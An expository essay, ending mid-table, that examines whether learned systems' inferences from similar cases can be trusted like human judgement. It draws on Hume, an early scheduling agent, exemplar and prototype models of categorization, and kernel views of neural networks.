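# Human inference as pattern matching over similar cases, and what it implies for trusting learned systems

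## The argument from similar cases, and what its terms mean

People often judge something new by its likeness to things they already know. A doctor recognises a rash because it looks like rashes she has treated, and a friend guesses which film you will pick from the films you have liked before. This is pattern matching, which means comparing a whole case, including its content, with past cases rather than applying a rule that ignores the particulars. Many computer programs now seem to work in a similar way. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules, as in older software. Like a person, it has to generalize, or apply what it learned from known cases to new ones. Some people conclude from this likeness that we should accept a learned system's inferences on the same terms as a person's. Others reply that human reasoning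 differs in kind and that the likeness is only superficial.

Suppose an office assistant program has recorded for a year which meeting invitations its user accepts and which she declines. A colleague in another department then invites her to a budget review on Friday at four. The program infers that she would decline. Her secretary, who has worked beside her for the same year, infers the same. Hardly anyone would find it odd if he sent the refusal himself. Should she let the program send it?

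*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an early program of this sort, built at the MIT Media Lab and modeled on a personal secretary. The program stores what the user did in each situation, along with thirty-two details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's schedule for that day and week. When a new invitation arrives, it finds the five closest stored situations, giving more weight to details that have correlated with the user's past choices. It scores each action the user took in those five and predicts the one with the highest score. It also computes a confidence figure, which can fall to zero when the user acted differently in the closest situations. The user sets two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one, the program shows her its prediction, and above the higher one, it answers the invitation without asking.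 In setting these thresholds, she acts as the operator, meaning the person or body that decides whether anyone acts on a system's output and is responsible for the result.

Kozierok and Maes tested the program only on simulated data from an invented group of a professor, her director and six students, whose habits and replies were also made up. Over the simulated months, wrong predictions became rarer and confidence in the right ones began to rise. This is decent evidence that the mechanism can pick up regular habits, but weak evidence about how it would do with real users, whose habits nobody has written down in advance.

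### The argument in numbered premises

The case for letting the program answer goes like this:

1. People infer what a thing is, or what someone wants, from similar past cases.
2. Learned systems do so too.
3. We accept such inferences from people who have a good record.
4. So we should accept them from learned systems that have an equal record.

Conclusion (4) follows only if we assume that a good record at judging from similar cases is all that makes it reasonable to accept the secretary's guess. If we also rely on his readiness to ask her, or on his having to answer to her for a mistake, then a program with an equal record still lacks something that he has.

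### Hume and the first premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people reason from similar cases. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he wrote, "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." He thought this summed up everything we conclude from experience. For example, bread has fed us before, so we expect another loaf of the same colour and texture to feed us too, although we cannot learn through our senses or reason what makes bread nourishing.

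Hume also held that no chain of reasoning carries us from the old loaf to the new one. A child who has burned a hand on one candle keeps away from all candles, and nobody supposes that the child has worked through an argument. Nor could a philosopher supply one from experience, since every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past, which is the very thing in doubt. (Hume did not advise anyone to stop eating bread. As someone who has to act, he wrote, he was quite satisfied; he wanted to know what the satisfaction rested on.)

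Hume limited the claim to matters of fact. He excluded geometry and arithmetic, which he thought we can establish by thought alone. What a particular person will do on Friday is a matter of fact. One of Hume's examples is a man who believes his friend is in France because he knows the friend's earlier resolutions and promises, and the secretary reasons in much the same way.

Hume observes that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet no one expects them all to taste the same. He says that only a long run of uniform experience makes us confident about a particular kind of thing. It seems to follow, though Hume does not spell this out, that experience has to teach us which similarities to rely on as well as what to expect from them. For example, two invitations can look almost identical but differ in the one detail that matters to the person answering them.

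Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, offers a modern version of the first premise. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he described a person as "a huge analogy machine" more than a deliberate reasoner. This is only an informed opinion, and better evidence comes from psychologists' exemplar models. These models classify a new case by its summed similarity to remembered examples, and experimenters can test them against what people do.

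### Networks, training, categories and preferences

The second premise is plainly true of Kozierok and Maes's program, which stores past cases and looks up the nearest ones. It is less obviously true of neural networks, which make up most of today's learned systems.

A neural network consists of very many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit passes a number to units in the next layer, and each connection has a positive or negative strength that determines how the number affects the receiving unit. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explains to Mounk how such a network can learn to tell pictures of birds from other pictures. The input is a million numbers, one for the brightness of each point in a grey image. Units in the first layer respond to short pieces of edge. Units in later layers respond to combinations of edges that might be a beak or an eye, and units in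 still later layers respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head. The last layer gives a percentage for "bird".

The beak detector develops during training, without anyone programming it. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections using examples. The strengths start out random, so the network may give a 50 percent chance of a bird for any picture. Suppose it is then given a picture labelled as a bird and answers 55 percent. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every connection at once, whether a slightly larger or smaller strength would have brought the answer closer to the right one, and the training program adjusts each strength slightly in that direction. The new answer might be 55.001 percent. Over an enormous number of pictures, these small changes produce a network that can recognise birds. Large language models, the networks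 behind chatbots, learn from text in a similar way, but no one needs to label the text because the network predicts the next word, which the text already contains.

Training leaves the network with connection strengths and no file of old pictures to consult. So whether a trained network "infers from similar past cases" is a real question, and anyone who asserts the second premise should explain in what sense it does.

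The first premise mentions both what a thing is and what someone wants, which are different things to infer. Saying what a thing is here means putting it in a category, which is a group of things we treat alike for some purpose, such as birds, budget reviews, or invitations that can wait until Monday. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. We can often check a category by looking more closely at the thing, but we have to infer a preference from what the person does or says, and different preferences can lead to the same act. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* opens with Alice, who orders a boxed lunch that includes an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had one, we may infer that she likes eggplant sandwiches a good deal, but if every box had one, we can't infer anything from her order about whether she likes eggplant.

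The same is true of the invitation. The user may decline the Friday review because budgets bore her, because she avoids the colleague who called it, or because her train leaves at half past three. A program that only predicts her reply doesn't need to identify which reason is hers. Kozierok and Maes rated their program's suggestions by how often they matched what the user decided to do, so the program's record is about actions. She might accept every invitation from her director and want none of them, and the program would score perfectly without having learned anything about what she wants. The "equal record" in the conclusion therefore covers less than "what someone wants" in the first premise.

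### Do we accept such inferences from people?

We mostly seem to trust human decisions without an explanation. Bonezzi (2022) and colleagues point out that judges assess defendants, recruiters assess candidates and doctors make diagnoses every day without explaining how they reached their conclusions. Three experiments by the team suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), summarising the work for the British Psychological Society, reports that the team attributes this to our mistaken belief that we understand how other humans decide.

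This supports the third premise as a description of what people do, but the conclusion is about what we should do. If our ease with human judgement rests partly on an illusion of understanding, we could be consistent either by asking more of secretaries or by asking less of programs. The argument needs the stronger claim that we are right to accept the secretary's inference based on his track record.

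A closely related argument has received a good deal of attention. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspected that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overrate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out their reasoning in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Even if this argument succeeds, it only removes one complaint against learned systems, whereas the argument from similar cases is meant to give people a positive reason to act on what those systems infer.

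### Where the objection lands

The objection that human reasoning differs in kind comes in at least two versions, and they hit different premises.

The linguist Noam Chomsky rejects the first premise, the claim about people. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he denied that the human mind is "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". He applied the phrase to ChatGPT, so he grants something like the second premise, at least for chatbots.

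Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, dispute the word "too" in the second premise. They accept that people draw on memories of past events to see analogies and interpret new situations, but they deny that a language model does the same when it continues a text in a statistically likely way. On their view, the outputs are similar but the judgements are formed differently.

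Levine takes a milder position between these in *the difference between human and artificial intelligence*. He grants that people look for patterns in what they read and hear, somewhat as a language model does. But when he wanted to know what to see in Cornwall, he went to two guidebooks he had come to trust over the years, whose publishers had hired writers they trusted. On this account the first premise is true but leaves a lot out. That may be enough to weaken the argument, because if the secretary owes his good record to what the premise leaves out, the record is poor evidence for how well anyone does from similar cases alone.

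None of these writers needs to dispute the third premise, and a defender of the program might retreat to it, arguing that people and learned systems have equal records and that this settles the question, however each of them works. This is a respectable argument, but it is a different one, because it no longer uses the first two premises or the resemblance between people and learned systems. To use the resemblance again, the defender has to say what kind of resemblance it is and what it adds to the record.

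### Three senses of "resembles"

The program might resemble the secretary in any of these ways:

- Same answers: they agree on most invitations and are right about equally often.
- Same errors: when they go wrong, they go wrong on the same invitations.
- Same inner process: they reach their answers by the same steps.

The secretary and the program can be equally accurate without making the same errors. Suppose each judges the same hundred invitations and gets ninety right. They might get the same ten wrong. Or the secretary might get ten wrong because he had not heard about a new project, while the program gets ten others wrong because their subject lines were misleading.

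Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give a way to measure the difference. Two judges who are usually right will agree a great deal by luck alone, so the first step is to work out how much. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors have nothing to do with each other, the expected share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the secretary and the program that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Error consistency, written κ, is then

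κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

If they miss the same ten invitations, the observed share is 1 and κ is 1. If they have no misses in common, the observed share is 0.80 and κ is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and sixteen image-recognition networks of the time. People and networks both scored around 96 percent on ordinary photographs. On line drawings, and on pictures of one object with the surface texture of another, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance, while people's errors overlapped well with other people's. The scores on ordinary photographs did not show this difference.

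Two systems can make the same errors without using the same process. Geirhos and colleagues use the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always produce the same result. Suppose the user once told her secretary that she takes no meetings after two on Fridays. The program never received that instruction, but it predicts from the five nearest cases, all late Friday meetings that she declined. The secretary and the program both predict that she will decline the next one. When the president of the company asks for Friday at four and she accepts, both are wrong.

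People who compare secretaries with programs tend to overlook how much a secretary learns in ways like this. Schiaffino and Amandi, who compare software assistants with human ones, note that a human assistant also learns by asking the employer, from explicit instructions and feedback, and from other assistants' experience. The difference may not show for a long time. Suppose the user kept Fridays free because she taught a class, and the class ends in June. The secretary knows the reason for the rule and can drop it the same week, while the program keeps declining Friday invitations until it has enough new cases. To deal with this problem, Kozierok and Maes planned to let users tell the program when part of their recent behaviour would no longer be a good guide, which they thought necessary in places like universities, where schedules change often. So even if the secretary and the program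 make nearly the same errors on one year's invitations, their different processes can give different answers on the first invitation of a new kind.

Hinton is enthusiastic about comparing brains with neural networks, but he told Mounk that how far the brain learns the way large language models do is a "huge open question". He thinks the two are quite similar at an abstract enough level, because both need a way to determine which connections to strengthen and which to weaken. But nobody knows how the brain does this, and he sees reasons to suspect that it uses a different method. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has more than enough connections for that much experience, while the largest language models have to fit what they learn from trillions of examples into roughly a trillion connections.

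## How people sort new things by remembered examples

Psychologists can study how people sort things without knowing how the brain adjusts its connections. They invent unfamiliar objects, teach volunteers which of two groups each one belongs to, and then test the volunteers, often on objects they have never seen. The answers, especially the mistakes, are evidence of what the volunteers learned.

Since the 1970s, much of the debate about how people categorize things has been between two accounts. In the exemplar account, people remember particular past cases, called exemplars, and compare a new thing with all of them. In the prototype account, people form a summary of a category's typical features, called a prototype, and compare the new thing with that. Both accounts rely on likeness to past cases, so either would support the premise that people infer what a thing is from similar cases. They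 differ on how much of those cases people remember, so they predict different errors.

### The exemplar model, step by step

Medin and Schaffer proposed an influential early exemplar model in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), and Nosofsky generalized it in later papers, including *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification-Categorization Relationship* (1986).

The model treats every remembered case as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, such as shape or colour. The distance between a new case i and a stored case j is

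d = Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

where xᵢₖ is the value of case i on dimension k. The number wₖ is an attention weight, which stands for how much the person cares about that dimension. The weights add up to 1, and a dimension the person ignores has a weight of 0.

Distance then becomes similarity:

s = exp(−c·d)

Two identical cases have a similarity of 1, and similarity shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The sensitivity c sets how fast it shrinks. With c = 1, a stored case at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.37, and one at distance 3 has a similarity of 0.05. As *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains, this curve makes the closest exemplars count most, while several close ones still count for more than one. A single case at distance 1 outweighs seven at distance 3. (In machine learning, a function that turns two cases into a similarity like this is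 a kernel.)

Finally, the model adds up the new case's similarity to every stored member of category A, does the same for category B, and takes the ratio:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the two sums, and P(A) is the probability that the person answers "A".

Suppose you remember just two objects. The A has the same shape as the new object but differs from it by 2 in colour. The B has the same colour but differs by 2 in shape. With c = 1, everything depends on which feature you attend to:

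| Attention to shape | Distance to A | Distance to B | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The objects and the memories are the same in all three rows. An invitation works the same way if it comes from the same person as one you accepted but is for the same hour as one you declined. Two people with identical memories can therefore sort the same thing differently, even though both are relying on similar cases.

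Kozierok and Maes's scheduling program comes close to this model because it stores cases and weights their details. It uses only the five closest cases, whereas the exemplar model uses all of them, but distant cases add so little that the two methods will often give the same answer.

### One summary per category

A prototype model can use the same steps as an exemplar model, but with fewer points. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* compares the two models' equations, and the prototype version measures the new case's distance to each category's prototype instead of to each member. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) argues that, mathematically, the two theories differ only in how many points represent a category.

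Medin and Schaffer designed a set of nine items with four features, each with a value of 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. The item 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 shares only two, so if people compare items with prototypes, 1110 should be easier to learn.

The exemplar model predicts the reverse, at least when people attend to the features about equally. The item 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no members of B. The item 1110 is one feature away from one member of A and two of B, so it should be mistaken for a member of B more often. Medin and Schaffer's volunteers did find 1010 easier. Psychologists later used this set of nine items in at least thirty studies, with materials ranging from yearbook photographs to drawings of rocket ships, and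 exemplar models usually fitted the results better.

### Why exceptions defeat a single prototype

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, suspected that experiments like these were biased towards exemplars. When each category has only four or five members with little in common, people may memorise each item's label. Researchers also tended to analyse answers from the end of training, after people had seen every item many times.

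Smith and Minda therefore built larger categories with clearer centres and tracked learners from the first trial. Each category contained seven six-letter nonsense words. In one version, the first category had the prototype gafuzi and also contained wafuzi, gyfuzi, gasuzi, gafuri, gafuzo and wysezo. The second category had the prototype wysero. Wysezo is an exception because it shares five letters with the other category's prototype and only the z with its own.

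A learner who sorts the seven words by comparing them with the two prototypes will get at least one wrong, however she divides her attention among the letters. To get wysezo right, she would have to put more than half her attention on the fifth letter, the only one it shares with gafuzi. But gafuri differs from gafuzi only in that letter, so she would then get gafuri wrong.

An exemplar model can handle the exception because wysezo is one of the stored cases, with a similarity of 1 to the word on the screen. But that one perfect match has to outweigh the many near matches in the other category. If the learner attends equally to all six letters, the chance of a correct answer for wysezo is 0.39 at c = 3, 0.50 at c = 6 and 0.82 at c = 12. So a learner who stores every word can still get the exception wrong until she tells similar words apart sharply enough.

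### What learners did

In the longest version of the experiment with these categories, 32 students each sorted 560 words, half with exceptions in their categories and half without. Over roughly the first 200 trials, the students with exceptions to learn improved a great deal on the prototypes but not on the exceptions, even though they had seen each exception sixteen times with feedback. They wrongly grouped wysezo with wysero about as often as they sorted ordinary words correctly. They later mastered the exceptions too.

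Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers at each stage. They measured the error by taking the difference between the predicted and observed probability for each word, squaring it and adding up the squares. They then repeated the exercise with smaller, poorly separated categories of four words each. Lower numbers are better:

| Categories | Trials | Prototype error | Exemplar error |
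|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words each, with an exception | First 168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Seven words each, with an exception | Last 168 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Seven words each, no exceptions | Last 168 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Four words each, prototypes cannot sort them all | Last 168 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Four words each, prototypes can sort them all | Last 168 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

When each category had four words, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage. Smith and Minda concluded that people learning larger categories tend to start with something like a prototype and come to rely on exemplars as the individual words become familiar. They also checked whether the students were following a simple rule about one or two letters, but in their first experiment such rules fitted far worse than the prototype model.

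Their strongest evidence for early prototypes was that the exemplar model could not match the students' early scores on both prototypes and exceptions. When they fitted it to the students' poor scores on exceptions, it predicted prototype scores 19 percentage points too low. When they fitted it to the prototype scores, it predicted exception scores 44 points too high.

Nosofsky and Zaki (2002), in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited*, replied that the comparison had mixed up what people remember with how they choose an answer. Smith and Minda's exemplar model turned similarity directly into a probability, so a learner whose memories favoured A by three to one would answer "A" three times in four. Real people may answer "A" nearly every time. Nosofsky and Zaki allowed for this by raising the summed similarities to a power γ:

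P(A) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

The gafuzi words illustrate the effect. In the original model (γ = 1), with c = 3 and equal attention, the chance of a correct answer is 0.79 for gafuzi and 0.39 for wysezo. With the same memories and γ = 3, the chances are 0.98 and 0.21. The students showed a similar pattern early on, with high accuracy on the prototype and low accuracy on the exception, and the model produces it without using a prototype. Nosofsky and Zaki also reported that the exemplar model did better when experimenters included new items, which people cannot have memorised.

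This reply seems to refute the claim that exemplars could not explain early learning, but it does not show that they do. Smith and Minda's exemplar model already had seven free parameters to fit fourteen probabilities, and γ adds another. Because the added parameter lets the model fit more patterns, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model.

Averages can also hide how similarly the exemplar and prototype models fit an individual person. In *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning*, the exemplar model fitted 27 of 42 learners better, and the two models fitted most of the others equally well. The average error was 0.91 for the exemplar model and 0.96 for the prototype model.

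The evidence that people sort by likeness is good, but after decades of experiments with a handful of artificial items, psychologists still disagree about what people compare a new item with. Showing that a learned system reaches its answers by the same steps as a person will probably be at least as hard, because there is no settled account of the person's steps.

### When people already have a rule

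The volunteers in these experiments had to work out the categories themselves. Someone who already knows a rule that gives the answer in every case doesn't need old examples, so we might expect her to ignore them.

Allen and Brooks (1991), in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, tested this by asking volunteers to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". They told the volunteers the rule in advance, which was that a builder had at least two of three listed features, such as spots or long legs. The volunteers practised on a small set of animals and then sorted new ones. Some of the new animals looked almost exactly like a practised animal from the same category, and others like one from the opposite category. The second kind was possible because changing one listed feature can turn a builder into a digger.

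People made more errors on new animals that looked like an old example from the opposite category than on those that looked like one from the same category. The rule was just as clear for both kinds, so the extra errors must have come from the old examples.

*Ignore Similarity If You Can* points out that an exemplar model with the best possible attention weights would avoid these errors, because it would attend only to the features in the rule and so sort exactly as the rule does. On an exemplar account, the volunteers erred because they failed to shut out features they knew were irrelevant. They may also have sometimes recalled the earlier animal's label without applying the rule.

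*Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) suggests that the effect requires a close perceptual match between the old item and the new one. But close matches are common in routine work. A secretary who knows that his employer has stopped taking budget meetings may still accept an invitation that looks just like last month's.

This challenges the view that people follow rules while machines match patterns. It is also a reason to be cautious about the secretary's good record, because the cases where similarity misleads him may be too rare to appear much in it.

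### From nonsense words to photographs

The experimenter decides what the features of a six-letter nonsense word are, but a photograph of a dog has no such list of features. To apply either model to photographs, researchers need numbers that describe each picture roughly as people see it, and nobody can measure those numbers directly.

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used neural networks to represent pictures as numbers. A network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a long list of values in its last layers, and those values can serve as the picture's position in a space of hundreds of dimensions. They then tested how well exemplar and prototype models, working in that space, predicted what people say they see.

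About 2,570 people made 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. About fifty people judged each picture. Nearly everyone agreed on most pictures, but the photographs were so small and blurry that people disagreed about some, and dogs and cats were among the pairs they confused most. These disagreements are useful because a model has to predict how many people will say "dog" and how many "cat", which is harder than naming the right animal.

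Battleday and colleagues tried five ways of describing the pictures. Two came from networks trained on labelled photographs. The others were the raw pixels, an older hand-designed method that records the directions of edges, and a network trained without labels. The description mattered much more than the choice between exemplars and prototypes. The models predicted people's choices well with features from the two label-trained networks and poorly with the other three descriptions. So, as Hume's remark about eggs also suggests, saying that people go by similar cases leaves out a large part of the explanation unless we also say in what respects the cases are similar.

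Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, even though an exemplar model compared each picture with a thousand stored members of every category and a prototype model compared it with only one summary per category. The group's conclusions about which does better have changed. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017), an exemplar model performed best, with several prototype models close behind. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), a preliminary version of the larger study, claimed that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. The published version says only that they can perform comparably, which seems the right claim to rely on.

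Simulations by Battleday and colleagues suggest that prototypes do so much better here than in the older laboratory studies partly because there are more dimensions. A simple prototype model divides the space with a flat boundary. With only a few dimensions, a complicated category may have no flat boundary that fits it, and an exemplar model with enough examples will do better. Adding dimensions allows many more ways to draw a flat boundary, so the two models can do equally well.

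An exception can disappear in the same way. If you record only whether animals have wings and whether they fly, a bat is a very odd mammal. If you also record fur and milk, it looks much more like the others. Perhaps wysezo is hard for a prototype model because a nonsense word has no other features to record.

Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that training shapes the last layers of these networks so that a flat boundary will separate the categories, which gives prototype models an advantage. They point out that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models when the features were raw pixels or edge directions, which nobody had shaped for that purpose. This helps their case, but both models predicted people poorly from those features, so I would not put much weight on the tie.

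The study also compared the networks' own answers with people's. On pictures where people agreed, the better network's probabilities matched human choices about as well as the psychological models did. On ambiguous pictures, the best prototype and exemplar models matched human choices better than the network alone. These models had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted their attention weights using human judgements, though they tested the models on pictures held out from that adjustment. The network's features evidently contained information about how people see ambiguous pictures that was not reflected in its final answers.

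Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, removed that advantage by building the psychological models into the networks. They replaced the usual final layer with a set of points for each category, and training adjusted the points and the features together. A network with one point per category is a prototype model, one with as many points as the category has training pictures is an exemplar model, and anything between is a mixture. The networks were trained only on correct labels, not on people's votes.

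With one network design, the ordinary version and the simplest prototype version both named 92.3 percent of the pictures correctly. But the error in predicting how people's answers divided was 0.78 for the ordinary version, 0.55 for the prototype version, 0.57 for the exemplar version and 0.45 for a mixture. Some of the improvement may only mean that the new networks gave less confident answers, because this measure heavily penalises a confident answer that many people disagree with. Even so, two networks with the same accuracy differed a good deal in how well they predicted human doubt, and their accuracy scores did not show that difference.

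## How a trained network draws on its examples

A trained network can't look up its nearest past cases as Kozierok and Maes's scheduling program does. But each training example slightly changed the network's connection strengths, and that change affects how the network answers other cases. We can calculate the size of this effect using a kernel, or similarity function. The exemplar model also uses a kernel.

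### The exemplar model as a kernel method

Statisticians often need to estimate how common a certain kind of case is from limited observations. One standard method is to put a small hump at each observed case, highest at the case itself and lower further away, and add up the humps. The shape of the hump is called the kernel. The total is high where many cases lie close together.

The exemplar model adds up the same humps. Suppose you remember N cases, of which N_A belong to category A. Apart from a constant that is the same for both categories, the estimate of how common the new case is among As is S_A / N_A, where S_A is its summed similarity to the remembered As. The share of As among all cases is N_A / N. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the two, which gives S_A / N. Doing the same for B gives

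P(A) = (S_A / N) / (S_A / N + S_B / N) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

and this is the exemplar model's formula. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995), in *Categorization as probability density estimation*, showed that most popular exemplar models are equivalent to a classifier of this kind, and that in most applications they predict nearly optimal performance. So remembering cases and comparing new ones with them is a good way to sort things, at least while new cases come from the same mixture as the old.

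A kernel can also be written as a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results, so that (1, 1) · (1, 0) = 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. In the exemplar model, similarity shrinks exponentially with distance. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) showed in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* that this kind of similarity is a dot product if each case is described by a suitable, possibly infinite, list of features. Neural networks also compare cases by a dot product, but they use a different list of features.

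### What one example changes

Let f(x) be a network's output for case x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each connection, how fast that output would rise if the connection became stronger. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a training example i. The loss slope L′ᵢ is how fast the loss rises as the output for that example rises, so it is negative when the output is too low.

A training step on example i changes the connection strengths by −η · L′ᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ), where η is the step size. To find the effect on some other case x, take the dot product of this change with the gradient at x:

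change in f(x) ≈ −η · L′ᵢ · (∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ))

The example's influence on x therefore depends on the size of the step, how wrong the network was, and the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product acts as a measure of similarity, and is large when changing the same connections pushes both outputs in the same direction.

Take a very simple network that scores how likely the user is to decline an invitation: f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here x₁ is 1 for a Friday meeting and x₂ is 1 for a budget meeting, and both strengths start at 0. The user declines a Friday meeting about something else, so the example is (1, 0) with a target of 1. With the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the target, the slope is f − y = −1. The gradient of this network at any case is just the case itself. A step of 0.5 changes the strengths to (0.5, 0), with these effects:

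| Invitation | Features | Dot product with the example | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, other topic (the example) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Friday, budget | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Monday, budget | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The network has applied what it learned from one example to every Friday meeting. The Friday budget meeting's score rose as much as the example's own, which can't happen in the exemplar model, where an identical case is always the most similar. With other features, the dot product could be negative, in which case learning that one invitation was unwelcome would lower another's score.

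### Domingos's claim and its problems

Training consists of many such steps, so we can add them up. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, did this for any model whose output changes smoothly with its strengths. As the steps become infinitely small, the trained model's output becomes

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where b is the output before training and the sum runs over all the training examples. K is the path kernel, which is the dot product of the two gradients added up over the whole course of training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average push from example i, meaning the average of −L′ᵢ, with more weight on the moments when i and x were most similar.

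Domingos concluded that a deep network is approximately a kernel machine, a model that stores examples and answers by a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to them. On this view, the network's connection strengths are "a superposition of the training examples", and using the network means comparing the new case with all of them at once. He thought this would explain why networks can fail badly on cases far from any training example. It also made him doubt the common view that deep networks discover new ways to represent their data.

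The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. Domingos points out that real steps are usually small too, but he leaves open how well the result holds for larger ones, and he had not proved it for every variant of gradient descent. A more serious difficulty, which he concedes in a remark after the proof, is that the coefficients aᵢ depend on x. In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes each example's coefficient, and the same coefficients are used for every new case.

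The kernel is also unusual. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's theorem, explains that people usually choose a kernel by hand before training. If that kernel is based on distance, we can see which examples are responsible for an answer because they are the closest ones. To find the closest examples under the path kernel, we would need the network's connection strengths at every stage of training. The theorem seems right about where a network's answers come from, but those answers are much harder to explain than the phrase "kernel machine" suggests.

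### The similarity itself is learned

The simple network above always compares cases in the same way, because its gradient at a case never changes. A network with one more layer already behaves differently. Let f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where a starts at 1 and the other two strengths start at 0, and train it on the same declined Friday meeting. While w₂ is 0, the dot product of the gradients at two cases x and x′ is

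(a² + w₁²) x₁x₁′ + a² x₂x₂′

At the start, both features have a weight of 1. After one step of 0.5, w₁ is 0.5 and the weights are 1.25 for Friday and 1 for budgets. After a second step, they are about 1.83 and 1.27. Two Friday meetings now count as more alike than two budget meetings.

This resembles the attention weights in the exemplar model, but a large network can learn to weigh features that no person would pick out. If invitations with long subject lines happened to be declined more often, the network could learn to treat two invitations as similar because both have long subject lines. So someone who hears that a network "judged from similar cases" still doesn't know whether she would call those cases similar.

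Training changes how similar two examples are to a network, but the amount of change varies between networks. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes two regimes that earlier researchers had identified. In very wide networks, or ones with large initial weights, the similarity hardly changes during training, and an ordinary kernel machine approximates them well. Narrower networks with small initial weights change their internal representations much more.

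### What a fixed similarity cannot do

Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel machines whose similarity measure is fixed and depends only on how many parts two cases share. They proved that such a machine's score for a new combination of familiar parts must be a sum of values, one for each of its parts or smaller combinations that appeared in training.

This rules out some simple inferences. Suppose A, B and C are three names for one project, and D, E and F are three names for another. The model receives two names and has to give a high score if they refer to the same project. It learns from pairs such as A with B and B with C, but it never sees A with C, D with F, A with F or D with C. Its score for each of these is a value for the first name plus a value for the second. So

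score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. The correct answers would be high for both pairs on the left and low for both on the right, which is impossible. The model can nevertheless get every training pair right, since it can store a separate value for each pair it has seen, and its training record would give no warning of the failure.

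The limit doesn't apply to every relation. To decide which of two projects has priority, the model can give each project a rank and subtract one from the other. It can also learn, in principle, that one feature matters in some contexts and another feature in others. But Lippl and Stachenfeld found that biased training data can cause errors even on these tasks, because the model partly memorises particular combinations or relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer. They report that their theory also captured how several kinds of deep image network behaved on tasks that can be solved by adding values. But the impossibility proof covers only models with a fixed measure of similarity, so the limit may not apply to a network that changes its measure during training.

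### Rules or examples

Domingos's theorem also applies to the first, one-layer scorer, which after its one lesson follows a simple rule of raising the score on Fridays and ignoring everything else. So even when a system is a kernel machine, researchers can't tell from this whether it generalizes by a rule or by similarity to whole examples, and they have to test what it does.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a test from psychology. The learner sees coloured shapes with the invented labels "dax" and "fep". Green things are daxes, purple things are feps, and shape is irrelevant. The final question is always what to call a green circle, but the training differs:

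| Condition | Training objects |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) |
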